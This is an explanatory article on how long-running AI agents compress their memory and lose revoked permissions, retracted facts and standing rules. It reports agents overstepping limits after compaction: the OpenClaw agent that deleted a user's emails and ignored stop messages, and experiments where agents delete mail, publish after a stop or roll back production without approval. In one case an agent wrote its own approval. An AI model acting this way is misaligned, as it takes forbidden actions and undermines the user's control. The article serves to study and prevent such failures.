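# Keeping revoked permissions and retracted facts in force when AI agents compress their memory

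## How long-running agents compress their memory

An AI agent is a language model working inside a program that lets it act. It reads files, runs commands, sends email, and chooses each step after seeing the result of the last one. Some agents work on one task for hours or keep a conversation open for weeks, which produces more text than the model can take in at once. The surrounding program therefore replaces the older text with a shorter version, usually a summary that the model writes itself. Engineers call this compaction. Compaction can lose the record that a user took something back. If a user gives an agent a permission on Monday and withdraws it on Tuesday, Wednesday's summary may include the permission but not the withdrawal, and the agent may then act on a permission it no longer has. In the same way, a summary can include a fact but omit the user's later retraction of it.

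In February 2026, an AI agent deleted emails belonging to Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, after losing her instruction to wait for approval, by her account. She was using OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, and Simon Willison (2026) reproduced her posts about the incident on his weblog. Yue had asked the agent to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The routine had worked on a test inbox for weeks, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. Her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, and "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction". The agent began running commands to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on a keep list. Yue sent four messages between 6:00 and 6:03 pm, the last of them "STOP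 OPENCLAW", but the agent carried on, and she ran to her computer to stop it. The OECD incident database entry, *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), reports that hundreds of emails were deleted.

The diagnosis is Yue's own, but *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later reproduced the failure in a controlled version of the task. Compaction does not explain the whole episode. The stop messages were only minutes old, and they may have failed because of a separate fault in how OpenClaw handled messages that arrived while the agent was busy. The instruction the agent lost was a standing constraint, a rule that holds until someone changes it, rather than a withdrawal. But a summariser that can drop an instruction not to act yet can also drop a notice that a permission has been revoked.

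### The context window and the harness

A language model keeps nothing of a conversation between calls, so the program around it has to resend whatever the model should take into account. This program, called the harness, builds the model's input (the prompt), runs the tools and manages the memory. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model the user's request, standing instructions and a list of tools. The model either answers or requests a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and calls the model again, repeating this until the model answers the user. The prompt for the user's next request includes all of this history.

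The prompt therefore only grows, and its length is limited by the context window, the maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that a model can handle in one call, input and output together. Anthropic equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages. In a demonstration in *Automatic context compaction* (Navid, 2025), a customer-support agent took 17 calls to handle five short tickets, and its input grew from 1,732 tokens on the first call to 10,642 on the last. At that rate, roughly 560 tokens a call, the agent would fill a 200,000-token window after about 350 calls and a million-token window after about 1,800. Bolin notes that an agent may make hundreds of tool calls in response to a single message.

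A larger context window postpones compaction but doesn't eliminate it. *The State of Context Engineering* (Breunig, 2026) traces the jump in window size, from about 128,000 tokens to a million, back to Google's Gemini 1.5 in 2024. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, now runs on models with million-token windows, and Anthropic says compaction works the same way there as it does at the smaller size.

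Developers also have reasons to compact well before the window is full, namely to reduce computation and maintain response quality. If each call adds k tokens and the harness resends everything, n calls process about kn²/2 tokens in total. Caching the unchanged part, as Bolin explains, brings the computation back to roughly linear growth, but the harness still has to send the long prompt on every call. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* advises keeping the active context small because responses get worse as a conversation grows. Breunig lists several ways this happens, including what he calls context clash, where newer information conflicts with older information still in the window.

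### The trigger and the summariser's instructions

Wang and colleagues write the trigger for compaction as ℓ(H) ≥ αL, where ℓ(H) is the length of the history H in tokens, L is the model's limit and α is a fraction that the developer sets. The harness then replaces H with a compacted context C(H). For a 128,000-token window and α = 0.8, this happens at about 102,000 tokens. Docker sets the fraction at 90 per cent for its agents. Other developers use a fixed count, such as the 150,000 tokens that was the default in Anthropic's *Compaction* as of May 2026. The rule doesn't depend on what the conversation contains, and a user who has just revoked a permission has no particular reason to know that compaction is about to start.

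In most systems a language model writes the summary, following a prompt from the harness. Anthropic's default prompt of May 2026 described the summary's purpose as continuity, so that the model could keep making progress on the task, and instructed it to write down anything helpful, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc." Navid offers a longer prompt with five headings: the task (including any constraints the user specified), the current state, discoveries, next steps, and context to preserve, such as the user's preferences. His version for the support agent has only three headings, for completed tickets, progress and next steps. Wang and colleagues similarly describe the general priority as objectives, working state and next steps.

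None of these prompts mentions permissions that the user has given or revoked. A model may well record a revocation under "constraints", but only the five-part prompt has such a heading, and it doesn't separate rules in force from those that have lapsed. Revocations also fit poorly with the prompts' stated purpose, because they usually mean there is something the agent no longer has to do, while the summary is built around next steps.

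### Other ways of shortening a context

The crudest method is to drop the oldest turns. Google's *Session compacting with the Prompt API* (2026) describes how Chrome does this for its built-in model. When the context window fills, Chrome deletes pairs of prompts and replies, starting with the oldest, until the new prompt fits. Since a withdrawal always comes after the permission it withdraws, the permission is deleted first. This is safer than losing the withdrawal first, as long as no copy of the permission exists elsewhere. However, a standing constraint in the opening message is also deleted first, even though it still applies.

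A second method, masking, removes old tool outputs but keeps the conversation. Anthropic's *Context editing* recommends it for agents that use tools heavily. By default, clearing starts at 100,000 input tokens and keeps the three most recent tool uses with their results. The model can still see that the earlier calls took place. A revocation that the user typed into the chat survives masking. If the agent instead read the revocation through a tool, such as in an email or a ticket comment, it is removed with the rest of the old output unless the developer has exempted that tool.

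Model-written summaries can condense much more than trimming or masking, but the model then selects what to keep. *Compaction*, the UK AI Security Institute's guide to context compaction in its testing toolkit Inspect, accordingly recommends trimming and masking for short or medium tasks where as much context as possible should survive. It recommends summaries as the general fallback where a provider has no compaction method of its own.

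Hierarchical schemes use layers of summaries. One form occurs automatically in any long session, because the second compaction takes the first summary as part of its input. Navid's support agent compacted twice. The first summary gave a customer's tracking number in full and recorded that the draft reply had promised a check by the logistics team. The second mentioned only a tracking number "reported invalid", with its category and team. That was harmless, since the ticket was closed, but the number could no longer be recovered from the agent's context. In another form, a main agent hands a subtask to a sub-agent with its own context window and receives only a report, so it never sees what the report omits. Anthropic explains that a sub-agent in Claude Code can read large files without any of their text entering the main conversation.

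### What current products keep word for word

When Claude Code compacts a conversation, it summarises the history, including what the user typed, and then reloads most of what it loaded at the start of the session. A rule in the project's main instruction file, CLAUDE.md, therefore comes back word for word. Rules that apply only to certain folders do not, because they enter the conversation when the agent touches a matching file and are summarised like any other message. Claude Code also rereads up to five recently modified files, though a file of more than 5,000 tokens comes back only as a path. It also restores instruction texts called skills, but cuts off the ends of long ones and drops the oldest when the total gets too large. Anthropic advises moving any rule that must persist into CLAUDE.md, where a revocation would survive compaction. A revocation given only in the chat survives only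 if the summary includes it.

Developers who build on Anthropic's API have more choice. They can keep the most recent turns word for word and summarise only the older ones, or replace the default summary prompt with their own. The harness in Navid's demonstration uses the default prompt and replaces the entire message list, including the user's original request, with one summary. It sends the system prompt, which holds the developer's instructions, separately with each request and leaves it unchanged.

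OpenAI's approach is harder to inspect. Its API returns an encrypted "compaction item" that, according to OpenAI, carries forward the important state and reasoning and is not meant for human readers. Some items from the old context window may accompany it. *Codex CLI Context Compaction* (Vaughan, March 2026) reports that Codex rebuilds the context from one summary plus up to 20,000 tokens of the latest user messages. A recent revocation would then survive in the user's own words, while an older one would have to come through the encrypted item. OpenClaw can run on top of Codex, but by its own account it then has neither a readable summary nor a list of the entries Codex kept, so an operator cannot simply look to see whether a revocation is still there.

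OpenAI treats a few settings with more care. If a developer has changed the reasoning effort or output format during a conversation, automatic compaction puts the latest value of each directly after the compaction item. A withdrawn permission would need something close to this, with a fixed rule restating the current value instead of a summariser judging what to keep. But OpenAI's rule covers only those two fields, and developers who trigger compaction manually have to restate the values themselves. Tools that a developer added mid-conversation also survive automatic compaction but not manual compaction. For remote tool servers, the item holds only a label and the developer has to supply current credentials with the next request, so the item doesn't carry revoked credentials forward.

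In Codex, a superseded permission can also stay in the prompt before any summary exists. At the start of a session, the harness inserts a message describing which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask for approval. If the user later changes the approval mode, Codex appends a new message in the same format and leaves the old one in place, because editing earlier text would invalidate the cache. The prompt then contains both versions, and only their order indicates which one applies.

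According to documentation from shortly before Yue's incident (OpenClaw, 2026), OpenClaw summarised older conversation and kept recent messages intact. An instruction from the start of a long inbox job would fall in the older part. OpenClaw's *Compaction*, from April, adds that the full history stays on disk and that the harness reminds the agent to save important notes to memory files before compaction.

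### Memory that outlasts the session

Those memory files are part of persistent memory, a store outside the context that the agent reads from and writes to across sessions. Anthropic compares it to structured note-taking. Compaction, masking and truncation, by contrast, all work on the context of one running conversation. In Cloudflare's agent platform, the harness inserts facts and instructions from memory into the system prompt, separately from the conversation history.

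Memory stores grow too, and many systems consolidate them by merging or rewriting entries. Suppose one note reads "may archive newsletters without asking" and a later one reads "ask before archiving anything from the bank". Merging them into "may archive routine mail" loses the exception for the bank. Compaction can make the same mistake, but a bad summary affects the session that produced it, whereas a bad memory entry affects every later session that loads it, possibly months later and in unrelated work. Breunig keeps memory switched off in his chat assistants because of a related problem. The model mixes up its notes about his job with its notes about a project with his son.

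### Where the copies are

A single statement from a user can thus exist in several places at once.

| Place | How the statement gets there | Effect of compaction |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript on disk | The harness logs each message | None, in systems that keep the full history |
| Live context | The harness resends the conversation | Older messages go; recent ones may stay word for word |
| Summary | The model writes it during compaction | The next compaction rewrites it |
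| Memory store | The agent saves a note | None; consolidation may rewrite it later |
| Instruction files and other files | A user or the agent writes them | None on disk; the harness may reload them in full, in part or not at all |
| Sub-agent's context | The main agent passes the statement on with a subtask | The sub-agent's own history compacts separately |

A new message does not automatically update copies of earlier instructions stored elsewhere. Suppose a user tells an agent that it may delete old newsletters. The agent saves this permission to memory and passes it to a sub-agent sorting a second mailbox. Later the user writes, "Actually, don't delete anything." That message reaches the transcript and the main agent's live context. The memory note and the sub-agent's instructions still contain the permission, and at the next compaction the summariser may leave out the one message in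 the live context that contradicts them.

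## Kinds of withdrawal and how each can be lost

In the newsletter case, one message ended one permission. Longer tasks usually contain several withdrawals, some of facts and some of permissions, and the agent has to respond to each kind differently.

### The release agent

Suppose a company uses an agent to prepare new versions of its web service and deploy them to production, where customers use them. The agent also decides how many servers to run. The service's owner and the test team both write to it in one long conversation.

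| Turn | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 | The owner lets the agent deploy to production without asking |
| 30 | The test team's load test reports that one server handles 4,000 requests a second |
| 34 | The agent, expecting a peak of 6,000 requests a second, concludes that two servers suffice and writes this into its plan |
| 140 | The owner requires approval before every deployment |
| 150 | The test team withdraws the load test and gives no new figure |
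| 200 | The harness compacts the conversation |

Turn 140 ends the permission from turn 12 without mentioning it. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026), a benchmark of legal questions for language models, has a separate category for a similar problem in law, implicit repeal, where the model must infer that a later act supersedes an older one without a repeal clause. At turn 200, the summariser has to make a similar inference about two messages 128 turns apart. The plan from turn 34 is harder still to handle, because nobody has withdrawn the plan itself, but its only support was the load test.

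### Retraction, correction, revocation and expiry

A retraction withdraws a factual claim without replacing it. After the retraction in turn 150, the agent no longer has a reliable figure for how many requests a server handles, but it has not learned that the figure is below 4,000. In belief revision theory, giving up a belief without adopting its opposite is called contraction.

A correction withdraws a claim and replaces it with another. If the test team had written that the figure should have been 2,500, two servers would handle only 5,000 requests a second and the agent would need a third. Corrections are probably easier to carry through a summary than retractions, because the summariser has a new number to write down.

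A revocation withdraws a permission. In turn 140, the owner does this and also imposes a standing constraint that the agent must get approval. The owner could have revoked the permission without adding the constraint by writing "you no longer have my general permission to deploy", but that would leave open what the agent should do instead.

Expiry needs no later message, because the original statement includes its own end, as in "you may deploy without asking until Friday". A summary that omits "until Friday" turns a temporary grant into a permanent one. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents with long-lasting memory, describes a similar fault in stored credentials, which can keep giving access long after the user meant them to lapse.

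None of these acts changes the past. Caponetto's *Actually, Scratch That!* describes retraction as retrospective but not retroactive, meaning that it ends the effects of an earlier statement from then on, but those effects held until then. If the agent deployed at turn 100 without asking, it had permission, and the withdrawal at turn 140 doesn't change that. Caponetto distinguishes retraction from annulment, the discovery that an act never had any force. If an impostor had sent the message at turn 12, the deployment at turn 100 would have been unauthorised all along. A summary that records only "permission no longer valid" doesn't show which of the two happened, and that matters if someone later has to review the deployment.

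### Revising a belief and updating it

A statement can also stop being true because the world has changed. Suppose the load test was sound, but engineers moved the service to slower machines at turn 150. The figure of 4,000 was right when the team reported it and is wrong now.

Katsuno and Mendelzon made this distinction standard in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1992). Revision incorporates new information about a situation that has stayed the same, while update changes beliefs to match a situation that has changed, as when a payroll database records a 5 per cent raise.

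The two operations can give different results from the same words. *Reasoning about Action and Change* (Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a basket that contains either an apple or a banana. The belief K therefore allows two possibilities, K = {apple, banana}. The agent then learns that the basket contains no banana.

- If this is news about the same basket, the agent revises. It strikes out the possibilities that conflict with the news and gets {apple}.
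- If somebody has just removed any banana that was there, the agent updates. It takes each possibility in K and moves it to the closest one without a banana. The apple basket stays as it is and the banana basket becomes empty, so the result is {apple, empty}.

Corrections are revisions and, like retractions, concern what was true all along. Revocations are updates, because the owner's message changes what the agent may do. The difference determines how far back the agent has to look. Whatever the agent did under the permission between turns 12 and 140 remains valid after the revocation at turn 140. But after the retraction at turn 150, the agent has to re-examine what it concluded earlier from the load test at turn 34.

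The agent can't always tell whether a fact was wrong from the start or has since changed. *An Abductive Framework For Computing Knowledge Base Updates* gives the example of a reasoner that believes a bird's wing is broken and then learns that the bird can fly. The wing may have healed or may never have been broken, and the new observation alone doesn't settle which. Similarly, if a second load test gives 2,500, the first may have been wrong or the service may have become slower. The agent needs three servers either way, but it should distrust the first test's other results only if that test was wrong.

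Dates help keep a withdrawn permission from being read as current. According to Friedman and Halpern, in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part II*, revision depends on whether the statements are static, not whether the world is. "At time 0 the block is on the table" stays true whatever happens later, while "the block is on the table" may not. Similarly, "at turn 12 the owner allowed deployment without asking" remains true after turn 140, but "the agent may deploy without asking" does not. A summariser that drops the turn number to save space turns the first statement into the second.

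### Four outcomes of compaction

At turn 200 the summary may contain the original statement, its withdrawal, both or neither. Suppose the owner then asks for the next release, and the agent follows whatever its context contains.

| In the summary | Deployment | Server capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Original and withdrawal | Asks for approval | Treats the capacity as unknown |
| Original only | Deploys without asking | Relies on 4,000 requests a second |
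| Withdrawal only | Asks for approval | Treats the capacity as unknown, if it can tell which test the withdrawal refers to |
| Neither | Asks or deploys, depending on its default | Has no figure |

Keeping both a permission and its later withdrawal is safe only if the summary also preserves their order. If it lists "may deploy without asking" and "needs approval for every deployment" side by side without dates, the agent can't tell which one is in force.

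Keeping only the withdrawal works well when the message states the resulting rule, as turn 140 does, but badly when it only refers to an earlier message. For example, "Forget what I told you about deployments" is useless once the memory no longer contains what the user said about deployments.

In every row, the summary may also contain the plan for two servers, which was based on the load test figure. If the load test and its retraction have both disappeared, nothing in the context shows that the plan depended on a measurement.

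If both messages are lost, what happens to the deployment depends on how the agent acts when it has no rule. Logicians who study norms distinguish two senses of "permitted". Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012), in *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic*, define a weak permission as the absence of a prohibition, and a strong permission as one that the rules state explicitly. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) illustrates this with a set of rules that lets people keep cats or not, as they like, and doesn't mention bobcats. Under these rules, keeping a cat is strongly permitted, while keeping a bobcat is at most weakly permitted.

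Once both messages are gone, no instruction covers deploying without approval, as with the bobcats. An agent that treats silence as permission will deploy, while one that asks by default before touching production will do what the owner wants without remembering either message. The default also determines whether revoking a permission has any effect when the owner doesn't also forbid the action. An agent that assumes it may do anything not forbidden will keep deploying after the permission is revoked.

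A cautious default does not help when the agent's memory keeps the original permission but loses its revocation. Governatori and colleagues note that strong permissions often serve as exceptions to a general prohibition, and the grant from turn 12 is an exception to "ask before touching production". The agent still has that rule, but it also has an apparently valid exemption from it.

How often an agent deploys wrongly after permission is withdrawn depends on what it does by default when its summary is silent. Let g be the probability that the summary contains the grant and w the probability that it contains the withdrawal, and assume the two are independent. An agent that takes silence as permission deploys wrongly whenever the withdrawal is missing, with probability 1 − w. An agent that asks by default deploys wrongly only when the withdrawal is missing and the grant is present, with probability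 g(1 − w). If w = 0.5, the first agent deploys wrongly half the time whatever g is, while the second does so 10 per cent of the time if g = 0.2 and 45 per cent of the time if g = 0.9. The two won't be independent in real summaries, but an agent that asks by default will still deploy wrongly more often if the summariser gets better at keeping grants and no better at keeping withdrawals.

### Losing a prohibition and losing a withdrawal

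Summer Yue's agent lost a prohibition that had been in force from the start, so what it did next depended on its default behaviour and on how the summary described the task. The controlled version by Wang and colleagues gives some idea of how a model behaves in that position. The summary dropped the rule against acting in 75 of 100 sessions, and the agent deleted emails without approval in 28 of those (37 per cent). It did so in two of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the rule. The agent therefore held back in most of the sessions where the rule was missing, even though at least one of the summaries had changed the task from suggesting deletions to making them.

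When a withdrawal is lost, the agent has less reason to hold back. Its context still contains the owner's clear permission to deploy, so even an agent that asks whenever it is unsure has no reason to ask. Checking the summary against the transcript may also miss the error. A checker that looks for a source for each sentence in the summary will find the permission in turn 12. To catch the error, it also has to search the rest of the conversation for anything that ended the permission.

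A stale permission is in one respect easier to find than a missing prohibition, because it leaves a false sentence in the summary that the owner can notice when reading it. Only someone who remembers the prohibition can notice that it is missing.

### Hard cases

The rule "do not delete any emails until I confirm" expires when the user confirms, so nobody has to revoke it. But it may be unclear whether the confirmation covers only the ten emails on the agent's list or the whole inbox. The approval requirement from turn 140 raises the same problem. If the owner approves a deployment at turn 160, the next deployment still needs its own approval, but "owner approved deployment" in a summary could be mistaken for a new general permission. The summary should name the approved version and record that the agent has already used the approval.

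Withdrawals can be partial. The owner might have required approval only for changes to the payment system, leaving the rest of the permission intact. Similarly, an administrator of a PostgreSQL database can take away a user's right to pass on a privilege while leaving the user the privilege itself. If the user has already passed it on, the command fails unless it includes the word CASCADE, which revokes the dependent privileges too. If the user also holds the same privilege by a second route, revoking one grant changes nothing in practice. Both problems can occur with agents, since the release agent may have told a sub-agent that it can deploy, and a project file may repeat the permission from turn 12. A revocation is therefore safer if it describes the action that now needs approval than if it cancels one particular grant.

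People also withdraw withdrawals, and Caponetto accepts that a speaker can retract a retraction. Suppose the owner writes at turn 170, "Forget what I said about approvals." The agent can work out the effect using a procedure that *Nevermind* (Bussière-Caraes, Incurvati and colleagues, 2024) proposes for conversations between people. The participants go back to the state just before the retracted statement and then reapply everything said since, except what depended on it. In one example, Shannon says it is raining, and Albert fetches an umbrella and remarks that it is blue. When Shannon takes back the claim about the rain, the remark about the colour still stands. Applied to turn 170, the procedure undoes turn 140 and restores the permission from turn 12. If compaction has already removed turn 12, however, the agent knows that a requirement has gone but not what it replaced. A reinstatement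 in full, such as "you may deploy without asking again", avoids this problem because it is a new grant and needs no history.

An ambiguous "never mind" is hardest to interpret after compaction. Suppose the owner asks for a draft of an approval form at turn 141 and writes "never mind" at turn 142. While the agent can still see the neighbouring messages, it can guess that the owner has dropped the form but not the approval requirement, or it can ask. If the summary lists only the requirement, the form and a "never mind", the "never mind" could refer to either. The agent should therefore settle the meaning before compaction. If it has to guess, it should assume the requirement still stands, since the only harm if it is wrong is one unnecessary question. People ask such questions too. Bussière-Caraes and colleagues imagine a family planning a trip, where one person takes back a weather forecast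 and another replies, "Wait, so what are we packing now?"

Finally, the person withdrawing a permission may have no authority over it. If the test team had sent the message at turn 140, it would not have revoked the owner's grant. Caponetto holds that speakers can retract only their own acts, though a different person may act for the same body. For example, Amnesty International gave Aung San Suu Kyi an award in 2009, and a later secretary general withdrew it by letter in 2018. A new owner of the service could likewise revoke the old owner's permission. PostgreSQL's *REVOKE* command similarly lets users revoke only privileges they granted themselves. A message from the test team is still a good reason for an agent to pause and check with the owner.

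Facts differ from permissions because anyone can supply evidence against a claim. A network engineer who reports that a load test ran on the wrong hardware has not retracted the result, but the agent should still stop relying on it. A summary that reads "the team now wants approvals" omits the information the agent needs to tell these cases apart. Authority (what entitles a stored item to influence an action) and provenance (where the item came from) are therefore two of the six properties that Ding and colleagues want developers to examine for every item an agent stores.

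### Must a withdrawal be remembered, or only applied?

At turn 200 the harness could apply the withdrawals by deleting the permission, the load-test figure and the plan for two servers, writing "ask before every deployment", and discarding the messages that prompted the changes. The result is short and has no contradictions, and later compactions have fewer messages to preserve. Keeping the withdrawn figure out of the model's context also avoids the clash between old and new information that Breunig warns about.

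But the load-test report may still be in a project folder. If the agent opens it at turn 230, it finds a figure of 4,000 and has no record that the test team withdrew it. The permission could come back too, as in the newsletter case. Distributed databases face this problem when an outdated copy returns, so they keep a marker called a tombstone for each deleted item to prevent the old copy from restoring it. Applying a withdrawal is enough only if the harness can reach every copy of the original statement and nobody will later need to know what was withdrawn, when and by whom.

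## What experiments show about rules and withdrawals after summarisation

Most experiments on compaction test standing constraints. They measure how often a summary omits one and how often the agent then breaks it. None of the large studies includes an owner who gives a permission and later revokes it. Their results are still relevant to withdrawals, but nobody has properly tested whether they apply.

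### The inbox experiment and CONPACT

To reproduce the Yue incident, Wang and colleagues filled an inbox with 460 emails, about 157,000 tokens, and set compaction to start at 100,000. They modelled the request and the rule on Yue's. The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and used OpenClaw's compaction prompt. It had a delete tool that worked without an approval step. After compaction, a scripted user wrote only "Keep going" or similar.

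The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but afterwards it deleted emails in 30 of them. When the researchers repeated the rule in the first message after compaction, it still deleted emails in 13. In one case it wrote its own approval and then deleted an email. In another it asked for confirmation while calling the delete tool, and went on to delete eight emails. Repeating the rule doesn't change the rest of the summary, which may now describe the job as deleting emails.

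The researchers made 20 summaries and continued each one five times, with a different phrase each time, so the 100 sessions are not 100 independent trials. The 25 sessions that kept the rule came from five summaries. The other 15 summaries omitted it, although OpenClaw's prompt has a heading for constraints and preferences.

The same paper introduces a larger test called CONPACT. Wang and colleagues wrote 15 constraints and inserted each into 50 long histories, which gives 750 cases per compaction method in each of three settings: chat, tool use and web research. The constraints range from not sending emails on the user's behalf to using metric units. One of them, which begins "Don't ask me to confirm before running commands", actually grants a permission. By default, the constraint appeared in the first user message of a 100,000-token history. A judge model was used to check whether the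 summary still contained the constraint, and its verdicts matched a human annotator's on all 50 cases the annotator checked.

Average retention was 17 per cent, but this figure combines very different results. It includes two methods that don't write summaries, one that keeps the last five turns and one that deletes individual tokens. Both lost almost every constraint, and the first would almost always discard a rule given in the opening message. The twelve results for summaries by open-weight models average 9 per cent, and the six for GPT-5.4-mini, which worked on longer histories, average 50 per cent. With OpenClaw's prompt, GPT-5.4-mini kept 98 per cent of the constraints in research sessions and 7 per cent in chats.

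The chats are also the least natural of the three settings. Wang and colleagues made each one by joining about 128 short conversations, so a summariser could reasonably treat a rule from the first conversation as applying only to that conversation. They therefore also tested 126 constraints that people had written in real GitHub issues, using the histories of coding agents that had worked on those issues. No method kept more than 28.6 per cent of these constraints.

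Losing these natural constraints did less harm than one would expect from the retention figure. Given the compacted context and two possible actions, a model chose the compliant one in 80 to 86 per cent of cases, even after the token-deleting method, which had kept less than 1 per cent of the constraints. Presumably the model would follow many of these rules without being told. It is less likely to respect a lost revocation in this way if the summary still contains the original grant.

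In chats, telling the summariser to preserve every lasting constraint raised retention only from 1 to 25 per cent for gpt-oss-120b and from 3 to 38 per cent for Qwen3, another open-weight model. Extracting the constraints separately from the summary kept over 90 per cent of them.

### Position, length and wording

Constraints near the end of a history survive more often. Wang and colleagues give these retention rates for gpt-oss-120b with OpenClaw's prompt in tool-use sessions:

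| Where the constraint stands | 100,000-token history | 50,000-token history |
|---|---|---|
| First user message | 36% | 59% |
| Middle user message | 57% | 70% |
| Last user message | 80% | 81% |

They attribute this to a constraint's distance from the instruction to summarise, which comes after the history and so is closer to late constraints. Halving the history brings the first message much closer to that instruction but barely moves the last. In the table, retention improves most for the earliest constraints and least for the latest. The best retention in histories of 10,000 tokens was about 90 per cent.

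This should favour withdrawals at the first compaction, because a withdrawal always comes later than the statement it withdraws. In the release example, if the summary keeps the grant from turn 12 with probability 0.36 and, independently, the revocation from turn 140 with a probability between 0.57 and 0.80, it keeps the grant but loses the revocation in 7 to 15 per cent of cases. The advantage disappears at later compactions, because both statements are then in the same short summary.

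Repeated use of a permission could also make it more likely than its revocation to survive compression. Keeping only the last five turns retained 17.5 per cent of the natural constraints, because the coding agents had sometimes repeated them while working. Similarly, a release agent that has deployed several times without asking may have restated its permission each time, while the revocation appears only once.

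Wording made a moderate difference. Starting the constraint with "This is an important constraint" raised retention for gpt-oss-120b from 9 to 22 per cent with Anthropic's prompt and from 24 to 38 per cent with OpenClaw's. Adding "For the rest of this session" had a slightly smaller effect, and using both phrases helped little more than using one. Repeating the constraint also raised retention, mostly over the first ten or so repetitions, with no further gain after about 30. This is of limited practical help because few users revoke a permission ten times and many do it in passing.

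### From a missing rule to a forbidden action

An omission matters only if the agent then breaks the omitted rule. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tests whether this happens, using episodes in which an agent receives a company rule, does unrelated work and then gets a request that would break the rule. For example, the rule may limit email to company addresses, and the user later asks the agent to send a contract to an outside lawyer. A program checks the agent's tool call for the forbidden effect, so the result doesn't depend on another model's judgement.

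Chen ran nine such tasks on seven models, for a total of 1,323 episodes. No model broke the rule when it was in full view. After one compaction, the violation rate averaged 30 per cent, ranging from zero for GLM-5.1 to 59 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. Agents never broke the rule in the 90 episodes where the summary kept it, but they broke it in 38 per cent of the 315 episodes where the summary dropped it. Some of these episodes included hostile text in the material the agent read, which can also cause the rule to be lost. In 81 episodes with only ordinary compaction, the rates were similar, at 0 per cent when the rule was kept and 40 per cent when it was dropped.

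A summary that drops a rule might be worse in other ways, so Chen also edited summaries by hand. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60 per cent of episodes when its summary lacked it, and in none when Chen put it back into the same summary.

Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for five rules particular to an organisation, such as a spending limit. It raised them by only 6 points for four general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number, because models often refuse such requests without being told to. The approval requirement from turn 140 belongs with the organisation's rules, because a model can't know from its training that this owner now wants to approve every deployment.

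Chen then had one model write the summary and another act on it, with 15 episodes for each pairing. The table gives the share of episodes with a violation.

| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

Chen's conclusion that the summariser causes the failure is well supported, since all three agents did well with GLM's summaries and GLM itself did badly with the other models' summaries. The agent also matters, although Chen concludes that it doesn't cause the failure. With DeepSeek's summaries, DeepSeek broke the rule in 14 of 15 episodes and Claude in five. A cautious agent gives some protection when the summary has lost the rule, but not enough to rely on.

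When Chen cut the summary limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88 to 23 per cent and violations rose from 7 to 28 per cent. A real harness would allow far more than 15 words, so limits near 300 are more realistic, at least for short histories like Chen's.

One compaction method, which keeps the oldest turn along with the newest ones, produced no violations because Chen's rule was in the oldest turn. The same method would handle revocations poorly. If the owner grants a permission in the opening message and revokes it halfway through, the method keeps the grant word for word and discards the revocation. An engineer who chose a method by its score on standing rules could therefore pick the one that handles withdrawals worst.

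In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) wrote the defective summaries themselves, so their figures show what happens when a rule is missing but not how often real summarisers lose one. In the main experiment they varied whether the task was urgent, whether the agent's context still contained its limits, and whether a forbidden action was technically possible. They ran every combination of these conditions five times for each of six tasks and five models, giving 1,200 runs.

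No agent overstepped when no forbidden action was available. When one was available, agents took it in 9 per cent of runs if their context contained the limits and in 55 per cent if it didn't. Urgency added about 11 percentage points to the second figure. In ten further tasks, all urgent and with a forbidden action available, the rate was 62 per cent without the limits and zero with them. On four of those tasks, the researchers also tried a summary that kept the limits. It led to no violations, compared with 87 per cent for the summary without them. These four tasks had some of the highest violation rates already, so 87 per cent isn't typical. The comparison shows that shortening the context caused no violations in these tasks as long as the summary kept the limits.

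One case closely resembles that of the release agent. An operator asks an agent for a plan to roll back a failed deployment, forbids it to carry out the plan, and tells it to wait for the release owner if a check fails. The check fails. The agent rolls back production when its summary mentions only the failed check and an available rollback target, but the same model asks the owner when the summary includes the prohibition.

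Another task resembles a withdrawal. An agent preparing a software release must not publish it after being told to stop. Agents published after the stop in 45 of the 100 runs in which publishing was possible. However, the summary omitted the original instruction to get confirmation before publishing and to cancel all work after a stop, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of losing the stop message itself.

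Ying and colleagues found no violations after restoring the limits, while 13 of Wang and colleagues' 100 sessions still had deletions after the user repeated the rule. The two studies used different models and tasks, but they also restored the rules differently. Ying and colleagues left the limits in place throughout, whereas Wang and colleagues' inbox agent got its rule back alongside a summary written without it. Restoring a revocation after compaction has dropped it may therefore work less well than never losing it.

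### Several compactions in a row

Long sessions go through many compactions, and Chen found that the violation rate rose from 0 to 78 per cent over four. Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026), in *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, measured the loss of the rules themselves. They took instruction files for coding agents from 20 public software projects and had a model repeatedly compress them to half their length, telling it to keep every safety rule verbatim. With Claude Code's compaction prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept 53 per cent of the safety rules after one round and 10 per cent after five. Three other models, also told to keep every safety rule verbatim, kept 45 to 52 per cent after one round.

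If a rule survives each round with the same probability s, it survives n rounds with probability sⁿ. A 10 per cent survival rate after five rounds therefore implies s = 0.10^(1/5) ≈ 0.63, or about 63 per cent a round. Actually, 53 per cent of rules survived the first round, and about 66 per cent of those remaining survived each of the next four.

By the same formula, a rule has a 90 per cent chance of surviving ten compactions only if each compaction has a probability of about 0.99 of keeping it. A summariser that keeps 90 per cent of rules each time, which would be excellent by the standards of these experiments, keeps only 35 per cent after ten compactions.

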